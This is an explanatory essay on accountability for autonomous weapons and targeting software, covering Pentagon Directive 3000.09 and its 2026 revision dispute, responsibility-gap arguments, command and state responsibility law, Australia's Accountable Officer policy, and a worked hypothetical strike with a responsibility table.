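# Autonomous weapons and accountability for military force: the chain of command, tolerance for error and civic oversight

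## What autonomous weapons change for those who command and oversee force

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Armed forces have had both for decades but now use them on a larger scale. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most of those drones still depend on a human pilot, but automatic target recognition is already routine there.

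Democracies hold their armed forces to account for killing through three linked arrangements. The chain of command establishes who made a decision. Law and military practice tolerate honest mistakes by people who decide under pressure. Elected civilians, courts, the press and citizens scrutinise what the armed forces did. All three depend on there being a person whose choice others can examine afterwards, and autonomous weapons and targeting software make that person harder to identify.

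### Selecting a target and suggesting one

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines it as a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

An old example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (a small explosive aircraft that circles until it finds a target) that homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. The people who launch it choose where it searches and for what kind of signal, and its seeker selects which radar to attack. An essay from the Hoover Institution classes it as basically autonomous but notes that its sensors cannot target people directly.

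Whether the Pentagon classes a weapon as autonomous depends largely on the word "select". It has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, for weapons meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that an operator sends against that formation is semi-autonomous, and one that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even though the two missiles could be identical.

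The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System, a form of decision-support software, for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme, and in effect the central system in the plan to connect the US services' sensors and weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces software of this general kind back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Current ones learn from data and can recognise tanks or soldiers in a live sensor feed, or rank possible courses of action for a commander. A common objection, which the paper also records, is that such software encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is making the decision only formally.

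People often sort these systems by the human's role in the decision "loop" that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and nobody can intervene.

Terms such as "human in the loop" are useful but imprecise. The Pentagon expressly counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, although the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats the Pentagon's definition as another name for "human out of the loop". An essay in the magazine Providence raises a deeper difficulty with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then flies to the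 expected area, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop is drawn around the pilot's decision or the missile's final approach.

According to the same essay, US policy has never required a human in the loop, except that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises one for decisions on nuclear weapons. Pentagon officials nevertheless often reassure worried audiences that policy always requires one.

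### The 2026 argument over the Pentagon's definitions

In early 2026 this vocabulary became the subject of a public dispute. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated with measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update; scholars writing in November were still quoting the 2023 text.

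In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon more widely, as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets unaided. They point out that the existing definition depends on what the human still does, not on what the machine is made of. Yet officials picture a drone when they hear "autonomous weapon". Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike would meet the same test, and Bondar and Mande expect such software to run without a human in the loop soon.

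Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for keeping the current categories but defining them more precisely. In one example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. This raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The commander approved an attack on a specific target group, and once the drones start searching the area for tanks that might have belonged to it, the human selection of targets has arguably lapsed. If the swarm's attack then violates the law, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is accountable.

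The two positions overlap. Tan also warns that AI agents that plan operations don't fit the present categories, and that future weapons may be only parts of a larger network. They differ mainly on how broadly to apply the term. Bondar and Mande are persuasive about software that can launch an attack by itself, but they would also bring under the directive any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That would include Maven, where a person decides, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A category that wide would no longer show whether a person chose an attack, which anyone tracing responsibility needs to know.

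The Pentagon's directive does have a gap, because it exempts any system that is not a weapon system. Software that points out targets to an operator is covered when it is part of a missile launcher but, on a plain reading, not when it runs on a headquarters server.

Even within the directive, the central standard is loose. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. Tan notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair point about war, but it leaves investigators with little basis for judging an officer's conduct.

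Other governments have defined autonomy to suit themselves. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) cites British doctrine from 2017, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Nothing in service met that definition, so Britain could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. It has since softened the definition. The American definition is so broad that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, though the Pentagon exempts mines from the directive.

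The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still reports that international forums have no agreed definition. A United Nations expert group has since agreed on one for lethal autonomous weapons, which adds to the American definition the condition that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. They would rather tailor each definition to its purpose. For accountability, the useful question about any system is which person, if any, chose the target.

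### Orders down, answers up

The chain of command is the line of authority from head of government to soldier, along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. The definition in Trump's memorandum covers only the downward direction, describing a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control flow. Another clause in the document holds commanders at every level accountable for obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, but it does not mention targeting.

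Many armies practise mission command, in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. They do this because plans go wrong and radios fail. A lieutenant who knows that the attack on a bridge is meant to let a convoy cross can call it off after learning that the convoy has turned back.

Unlike a subordinate with room to decide, a Harpy doesn't understand the purpose of its attack. It has a description of a signal and an area to search, but it cannot notice when the reason for destroying the radar has gone. The 2017 British definition in effect called for a machine that could understand such a purpose, as mission command requires. The Pentagon's rules compensate for the lack of understanding by requiring an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator. The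 judgment a lieutenant would have exercised on the spot has to go into those limits beforehand.

Autonomous weapons spread the decision to use force over more people and a longer time. The Hoover Institution essay argues that we should look for human control over an autonomous weapon in the stages before its use, when politicians approve the project, engineers design it and testers pass it, because the weapon is most independent at the moment of use. Air-crash investigators already work backwards in this way, from the wreck to the logs to whoever trained the pilot or made the faulty part. The method is sensible, but it traces responsibility to people outside the chain of command. A software engineer at a contractor doesn't take orders from a colonel and wouldn't face a court martial for mislabelling a radar.

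The number of people at the scene is set to fall, and each person replaced by software means one fewer witness. A typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, CSIS found, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The CSIS paper describes software as the only way to reduce that burden.

The chain of command is changing in the United States. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December on a plan for a new headquarters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

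Civic oversight is scrutiny of military decisions from outside the armed forces, by legislatures, courts, the press, campaign groups and citizens. The directive has recently received a good deal of this scrutiny. A week after Trump's memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite and asked what would offset any change that shortened testing or limited human judgment. In October, Oliverio (2026) reported on the findings of Congress's watchdog in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, noting that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

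Outsiders can count vacancies more easily than they can track autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In July, Tan found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

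### Two different rights to be wrong

People who write about civilian control of the military speak of a "right to be wrong", and the phrase invites confusion with something else.

Elected leaders may overrule military advice even when their judgment is mistaken, a principle that the political scientist Peter Feaver popularized as civilians' "right to be wrong". If a president forbids a weapon that every general wants, the country may lose a battle as a result. The decision still belongs to the president, and it is up to voters to hold the president accountable for it.

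The commander's latitude for error is the allowance that law and military practice make for honest, reasonable mistakes under pressure. A captain who fires on an ordinary truck because every sign indicated that it was a rocket launcher has made a terrible mistake but may not have committed an offence. The remedy is an investigation, and a captain who was reckless is not excused.

Autonomous weapons make it easy to pass off errors accepted in advance as mistakes made under fire. Under the Department of Defense directive, reducing the consequences of failure means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels", and the Pentagon says explicitly that this need not be the lowest possible risk. Somebody decides what is acceptable, usually long before any battle and with time to think. If the weapon later kills a farmer within that accepted rate, the official who approved it cannot use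 the captain's excuse of having decided under fire.

### One strike, three arrangements

Anyone who plans or carries out an attack has three legal duties. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties fall on people, including whoever launches a munition, and only people can breach them.

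Suppose a colonel sends a loitering munition to hunt air-defence radars in a valley for forty minutes. Her staff have told her that no civilian radar operates there. The munition picks up a signal and dives into a weather radar on a truck, killing two technicians. The weather radar was a false positive, meaning something wrongly identified as a lawful target.

In one version of the aftermath, the records show that the colonel relied on a two-day-old survey of the valley, which a captain had certified as current. Investigators can then judge the colonel's decision to rely on the survey and the captain's decision to certify it. They may find that the colonel acted reasonably and the captain carelessly, or that both made an honest mistake.

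In another version, the log shows only that the signal matched an entry in the munition's target library. A contractor had added the entry in a software update, and no officer had reviewed it. The army can forgive an error only if somebody made one, and here it has only a line of data to explain two deaths. Theorists call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm and no person can fairly be held to account for it.

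If the army announces that a technical fault caused a regrettable incident, a legislator cannot tell whether the army has excused a reasonable officer, protected a careless one, or fielded a weapon whose targets nobody checked. These cases call for different responses, and she can choose the right one only if she learns who made the decisions and why.

Officers' willingness to admit errors depends in turn on how overseers respond. If legislators and newspapers treat every admitted error as a crime, the next captain has good reason not to sign the survey.

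## Naming who answers before the weapon is used

By the time the colonel in the weather-radar example launches her munition, engineers, testers, lawyers and officials have made most of the choices that will shape the strike. If nobody has settled in advance who answers for which choice, the inquiry must do so afterwards, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

People also use "answering" to refer to very different consequences. An officer may have to explain a decision, or may lose a command or go to prison for it, and a government may have to pay compensation. Imprisoning an officer requires far more proof than demanding an explanation does, so an officer may have to explain a decision without being criminally liable for it.

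### What each person can know and control

Developers know the weapon best. They choose the data from which it learns to recognise targets, or write its library of signals, and they see when it performs badly, but they don't know where it will be used. In the United States they often work for contractors, while the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), applies to organisations inside the Pentagon. The directive requires the military departments to design weapons that leave room for human judgment, and a company's engineers are accountable mainly through its contract.

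Testers see the weapon fail during trials. The directive requires them to test it against adversaries who adapt, look for unanticipated behaviour, and test later software changes. A tester can record that every trial took place over flat desert, but cannot run trials in every landscape or make a commander read the report.

The legal reviewer judges a type of weapon, usually from documents and before anyone has decided where it will be used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own rules. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that states should have to review a weapon again if retraining changes its behaviour, because the army is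 then no longer using the system that the lawyer cleared.

The senior official who approves fielding, the release of a weapon for operational use, works largely from summaries but can keep the weapon out of service or restrict where units may use it.

A commander knows the terrain, the enemy and where civilians are likely to be, and decides whether, where and for how long the weapon flies, but can't inspect its code. The operator prepares and launches the weapon and sees whatever the screen shows. After launch, the operator can stop an attack only with a working link and an abort button.

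Philosophers have based an argument on the fact that the people who understand the machine don't know the battlefield, while the commander who does know it understands the machine only second-hand.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker and user cannot predict its behaviour, even in principle, and lack the control that blame requires. The machine itself cannot deserve blame. He concluded that if it causes harm, nobody is responsible, and society must either live with that or stop using such machines.

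Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. He added the moral premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it.

Sparrow then argues that none of the candidates can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong people, and it is autonomous partly because it can make choices they did not foresee. The commander gave orders, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less those orders determine whom it kills. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since no one can be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

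The premise about learning is the weakest for today's weapons. A Harpy does not learn in flight. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates, which is hard to reconcile with a munition that changes its own software between launch and impact. A milder version of the premise holds, since engineers can freeze a classifier trained on a million images and still fail to predict how it will treat a scene unlike any of them. But better testing reduces that uncertainty.

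The moral premise is also open to dispute. A gust of wind can carry a properly aimed shell onto a house, and few people conclude from this that artillery is unethical. Sparrow bases the premise on respect, arguing that the least one side owes the people it kills is someone who will accept responsibility for their deaths. This argument is persuasive when somebody decided to kill them, but much less so when they died because a part broke. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, it may be unclear which happened.

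### Putting the responsibility back on people

Militaries usually reply that the commander accepted the risk by launching. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon research centre in Hawaii, Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from institutional choices, not from the technology. The law of war requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what a weapon will do, and has never required the weapon itself to have intentions. A commander who cannot foresee this may not use the weapon, and if she launches it anyway, the launch is the wrong she answers for.

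This is a good answer to Sparrow because it requires blaming the colonel only for sending the munition, not for the target it picked. But the answer is weaker if she had good reason to think the munition was predictable, for example if the manual and the test certificate both wrongly described it that way.

Filler draws a comparison with the US Navy, which will relieve a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The captain is liable for the ship because she has authority over it, and she should have built a crew that could sail safely without her. Armed forces could apply the same rule to autonomous weapons now, but the penalty is the loss of a post. Sending the captain to prison would require proof that she was personally at fault, and the colonel with the faulty certificate may not have been.

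Another reply is that the developer, the tester, the officials and the commander share responsibility, each for what they contributed. This works when several people were careless, but if everyone involved acted reasonably, there is no fault to share or punish.

Sharing responsibility also gives powerful people a way to avoid blame. Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash" because confidence scores and procedural checks can let leaders regard a killing as technically authorised instead of as their own decision. Leaders who plead ignorance push accountability down the hierarchy, often onto the operator.

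The last reply is that the state is liable, whatever any individual knew, because the weapon belonged to it. Before turning to the state, this section considers how far criminal law can hold the superior responsible.

### Command responsibility and the missing subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors legally liable for their subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops murdered huge numbers of civilians and prisoners, especially in Manila. Prosecutors did not show that he had ordered the killings, and he said in his defence that he had not known of them because American attacks had wrecked his communications.

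A US military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in December 1945 of failing to control his troops. The Supreme Court refused to overturn the conviction, and the army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the United States had done its best to destroy Yamashita's control over his forces and then condemned him for losing it. A commander could make a similar complaint if held responsible for a drone after the enemy had jammed the link to it.

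Later law demands clearer proof of what the superior knew, but the standard differs for military and civilian superiors. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have had effective control of those forces and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

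The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower phrase, "had reason to know". Its leading judgment on that phrase concerns Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The trial judges had read the phrase to mean "should have known", but the appeal judges reversed them in 2004. They rejected negligence as a basis for liability and held that a superior could be liable only if information actually available to him put him on notice of crimes.

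Suppose a testing office has a report on a weapon's dangerous flaws and the colonel never asks for it. If the report never became available to her, she had no reason to know of the flaws under the *Blaškić* test, but a prosecutor can argue under Article 28 that she should have asked. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, takes a view closer to Article 28, holding that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information and so cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable.

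On either standard, command responsibility fits munitions poorly. It depends on an underlying crime by somebody else, and war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. A munition has neither, so there is no crime for which the superior can answer. The superior's duties don't fit either, because a commander prevents crimes by training soldiers in the law and punishing those who break it, but she can only restrict a munition, ground it or ask for a repair. The doctrine still applies to crimes by the people who use munitions. If a captain deliberately sends loitering munitions against a market, the captain's superiors are liable in the ordinary way.

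Miller proposes using the logic of command responsibility as a standard for weapon design. Under this standard, commanders should be able to understand a weapon's abilities and limits, restrict at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate why it did anything unexpected. This is a sensible specification for buyers, but it doesn't make the weapon a subordinate, and a court would still need to find a person at fault.

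A prosecutor might do better to treat the colonel as the attacker. Under the *Blaškić* judgment, a person who orders an act is also liable if aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying out the order will involve a crime. This rule is sometimes confused with the one for superiors. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" as part of the test for command responsibility, but the remark comes from the passage on ordering crimes. The paper's main point holds under both rules, since knowing what a system could conceivably do is not enough to convict.

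Malik and colleagues write about cyber weapons, but the timing problem they identify also applies to munitions. Because authorisation comes before the attack, a commander can deny having known what the system would do. Yamashita's troops killed people for weeks, during which reports might have reached him and he might have acted. A munition's mistaken dive is over in seconds, and Malik and colleagues observe that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no notice before the harm occurs.

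Proof of knowledge must therefore come from test reports, warnings and incident records that predate the launch. Prosecutors may have no such evidence the first time a munition attacks a weather radar. If it happens again, they may have a great deal, provided that somebody recorded the first incident and sent the report to the people who launch the weapon.

### What the state owes

States are easier to hold legally responsible than generals. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of any state organ, including the army, counts as the conduct of the state. If an army fields an autonomous weapon, its conduct is attributed to the state whether a sergeant or a computer picked the target.

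Legal writers often rely on Article 8 instead, which Malik and colleagues consider a mistake. Article 8 covers people outside the state's own organs who act on its instructions or under its control, and the standard is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not have effective control over everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, even though it had financed, equipped and organised them, selected their targets and planned their operations. No one has to prove such control when a state's own soldiers launch a munition.

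To hold a state liable, a claimant must show both that the act is attributable to the state and that the state broke a rule. A civilian's death in war is not by itself a violation. If the colonel took every feasible precaution and a part failed, her government may have done nothing unlawful and may owe nothing. The reply that the state is always liable is therefore too strong, at least under present law.

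An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and then there is nobody to convict. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" to deal with this problem. A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation instead of punishment. Crootof would hold the state responsible for serious violations of the law of war like these. A 2022 version of the proposal would also make states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians, which would clearly cover malfunctions that are nobody's fault.

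Compensation through war torts would help victims whether or not a prosecution succeeds, and would give defence ministries a financial reason to buy reliable weapons. But a ministry can pay without establishing who made the decisions, and a rich one may come to treat the payments as a running cost. War torts are also still a proposal, and no treaty provides for them.

A state's legal responsibility also does not oblige it to tell its own citizens anything. Malik and colleagues note that a government could document an operation well enough to satisfy international law and disclose none of it at home, so they want legislators notified within 72 hours of an authorisation. Inside a defence ministry, the practical task is to name who is responsible for each decision while those people still have a choice.

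### Three signatures, twice

The United States does this through the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

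The first review checks the weapon's plans and designs. They must leave room for human judgment, and the method of selecting targets must take account of the risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. The second review requires trials showing that commanders and operators can use the weapon with appropriate care, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon that could make it fail, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

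This list is useful to an investigator because identifiable people have confirmed each item by a certain date. If a munition went into service with no monitoring, three officials either failed to check or approved it anyway.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The military service that wants the change submits the request, so in practice it is the first to judge whether the change is substantial. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, must use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval.

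Many weapons don't need review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The acquisition rules must require someone to document why an exemption applies. The colonel's munition, which hunts radars over a distant valley without supervision, would need the review.

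In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, though the Pentagon must now notify Congress. On a plain reading, the waiver does not lift the military services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. A recorded waiver also makes responsibility easier to trace, because it puts one person's name on the decision instead of three.

It is much less clear how often anyone has gone through this procedure. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) reports that in 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Since then, the Pentagon has been reluctant to discuss particular weapons, including their reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).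 A signature may still help an internal inquiry, but it is of little use to legislators or bereaved families if they cannot confirm it.

### Australia's Accountable Officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of every AI-enabled function throughout the technology's life. The policy covers all military AI. That includes targeting software on a headquarters server, which the Pentagon's directive appears to leave out.

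The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves between stages, such as from purchase into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limits and controls and explain them to the successor. The department must document the transfer. Officers may delegate tasks down the chain of command but remain accountable for them, and former officers remain accountable for the decisions they made.

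The handover is the best part of the design. In the colonel's valley, the knowledge that trials had taken place only over desert could easily have been lost between the test range and the front. The Australian rules required someone to pass it on and someone else to receive it, so if it was lost, an inquiry can find the handover where that happened.

The policy is less clear about who answers for a strike. It makes the officer accountable for a capability "in its present state" in the life cycle, and the suitable posts it lists as examples are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities, who do not order attacks. A commander is accountable only under the general rule that all officials answer for their own contribution. The policy sets no penalty and does not require the department to publish an officer's name.

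Blycha and colleagues would build such rules into software. Their proposed register would record the Accountable Officer, the authority the officer had delegated and every handover. For certain kinds of attack, the weapon could fire only after several designated officers had each approved. A swarm that split into smaller groups would carry a record linking each group to its commander. The scheme is untested, and Blycha and colleagues leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

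Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human who must answer for the result. Even a perfect log provides only evidence, so somebody still has to decide before the weapon is used whose duty it is to check the target list.

### One munition and four causes

Suppose again that the colonel's munition destroyed the weather radar and killed two technicians. The munition had no link that let the operator watch or abort the attack. The cause could be any of the following.

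- **A sensor fault.** After long storage, a component drifted and the receiver misread the radar's frequency. The design was sound, the tests were thorough and nobody had reason to expect the defect.
- **A wrong target list.** A contractor added the weather radar's signal to the library by mistake. The testers checked that the update loaded but not what it contained. The colonel received a certificate that the list was correct and had no reason to doubt it.
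- **An untested environment.** Signals echoed off the valley walls and confused the seeker. The developer and the testers had both recorded that trials covered only flat desert. The lawyer and the senior official approved the weapon without restricting the terrain, and the colonel could have obtained the test report but did not ask.
- **An ignored warning.** Two weeks earlier, another unit had reported that the munition had dived at a weather radar. The report reached the developer, who put off the repair, and the colonel, who read it and launched anyway. Nobody else on the list received it.

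The table shows what each person would have to answer for. A cell is empty if that person did nothing wrong that contributed to the deaths.

| | Sensor fault | Wrong target list | Untested environment | Ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | *Empty* | Added a civilian signal | *Empty* | Left a reported flaw in place |
| Tester | *Empty* | Passed the update without checking its contents | *Empty* | *Empty* |
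| Legal reviewer | *Empty* | *Empty* | Cleared the weapon for all terrain | *Empty* |
| Senior official | *Empty* | *Empty* | Fielded it with no limit on terrain | *Empty* |
| Commander | *Empty* | *Empty* | Did not ask for the test report | Read the warning and launched |
| Operator | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* |

Seventeen of the 24 cells are empty. The sensor fault column is entirely blank, which makes it the clearest case of the responsibility gap. A guided bomb with a jammed fin could produce the same blank column, so autonomy did not create the gap. But a person selected the bomb's target, and an inquiry can at least examine that choice, whereas here the faulty component also selected the target.

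When an attack uses the wrong target list, the only people at fault are a contractor and a tester, neither of whom ordered the attack. An army can change this with little effort by requiring a named officer to approve every change to a target library, which would make that officer accountable for the changes they approve.

In the case of the untested environment, three people are each modestly at fault, and prosecution looks unlikely for any of them. The colonel was careless at most, and the *Blaškić* judges rejected carelessness as a basis for command responsibility. Article 28 holds commanders to a stricter standard but still requires a crime by a subordinate. Discipline is more realistic, and the senior official should face it as well as the colonel, because only the official could have restricted the weapon for every unit.

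The ignored warning gives investigators the clearest case because the colonel had read a dated report. It is less certain to support a criminal charge, because one earlier incident shows that the munition could attack a weather radar, but perhaps not that it was substantially likely to do so again. The case against her would be much stronger if she also knew that such a radar was operating in the valley.

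The operator's row is empty because the operator could neither see nor stop the attack. A video link and an abort button would change that only if the operator had enough time and information to use them.

Article 4 attributes all four strikes to the state. A breach of the law of war would be easiest to show for the ignored warning, because the law requires feasible precautions, and hardest for the sensor fault. An Accountable Officer could still answer for the sensor fault by explaining to an inquiry which storage limits and tests she had accepted and why, but it would be unfair to punish her for a defect that no reasonable test would have found.

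## Deciding how much error to accept

An inquiry may find that the colonel chose wrongly and still decide not to punish her. Soldiers always act on partial information, so some of their decisions will be wrong however careful they are. Courts and armies have long had to separate the mistakes they forgive from those they don't, but they worked out the distinction for people, and it is harder to apply to a munition.

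### The reasonable commander

The leading case concerns a retreat through northern Norway. In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic pulled a German army out of Finland, expecting Soviet troops to pursue him by land and sea. His men removed most of the people of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet pursuit never came on the scale he had feared. In 1948, in the Hostage case, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge of wanton destruction.

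The judges accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in hindsight, but held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). If Rendulic had honestly concluded from what he knew that military necessity required the destruction, his decision was not criminal, even if it was mistaken. This principle is now known as the Rendulic rule.

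The same judges held that a general in charge of occupied territory must read the reports that reach him and demand better ones if they are inadequate. If he fails to do so, he breaches his duty and can't use his resulting ignorance as a defence. The colonel who never asked for her munition's test report doesn't govern occupied territory, but this part of the judgment should still worry her.

Rendulic himself probably didn't deserve the benefit of his rule, because he may not have made an honest mistake at all. Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises the work of a team of historians, lawyers and ethicists. The historians found that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. Josef Terboven, the Nazi official who ran occupied Norway, proposed that devastation, and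 Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944. Rendulic passed on the order the next day. The prosecutors never pressed him on any of this.

The rule has survived anyway, but according to Hayashi, a commander's error must now be objectively reasonable as well as honest. An attacker who misidentifies a target after failing to check the available information has acted unreasonably, even if the mistake was honest.

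Criminal courts reach a similar result by different reasoning. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. The captain who mistook a truck for a rocket launcher did not intend to attack a civilian. Whether the captain's belief must also be reasonable is disputed. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* cites the English case of Morgan, in which the judges held that an honest mistake was enough, even if it was unreasonable. Hayashi wants the International Criminal Court to require that the belief be reasonable, because otherwise a commander could benefit from deliberately not looking.

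Valentin Jeutner argues in *Empathy at War* that asking what a reasonable commander would have done forces judges to put themselves in the commander's position and consider what she could see and how long she had to decide.

### The case against "zero defects"

Armed forces also have practical reasons for forgiving mistakes. Officers use "zero-defects culture" as an insult for a service where one visible mistake ends a career. They object that people in such a service report fewer mistakes but don't make fewer. Captains wait for permission, push decisions upward and leave awkward details out of the log. Mission command cannot work under those conditions, because a lieutenant who is free to use her judgment will sometimes use it badly.

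Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes the kind of candour this argument is meant to protect. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

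Ramos immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". Going by his account, he would probably pass the reasonable-commander test, since he believed what he was told and several sources agreed. Because he admitted responsibility, nobody had to find out who had made the decision.

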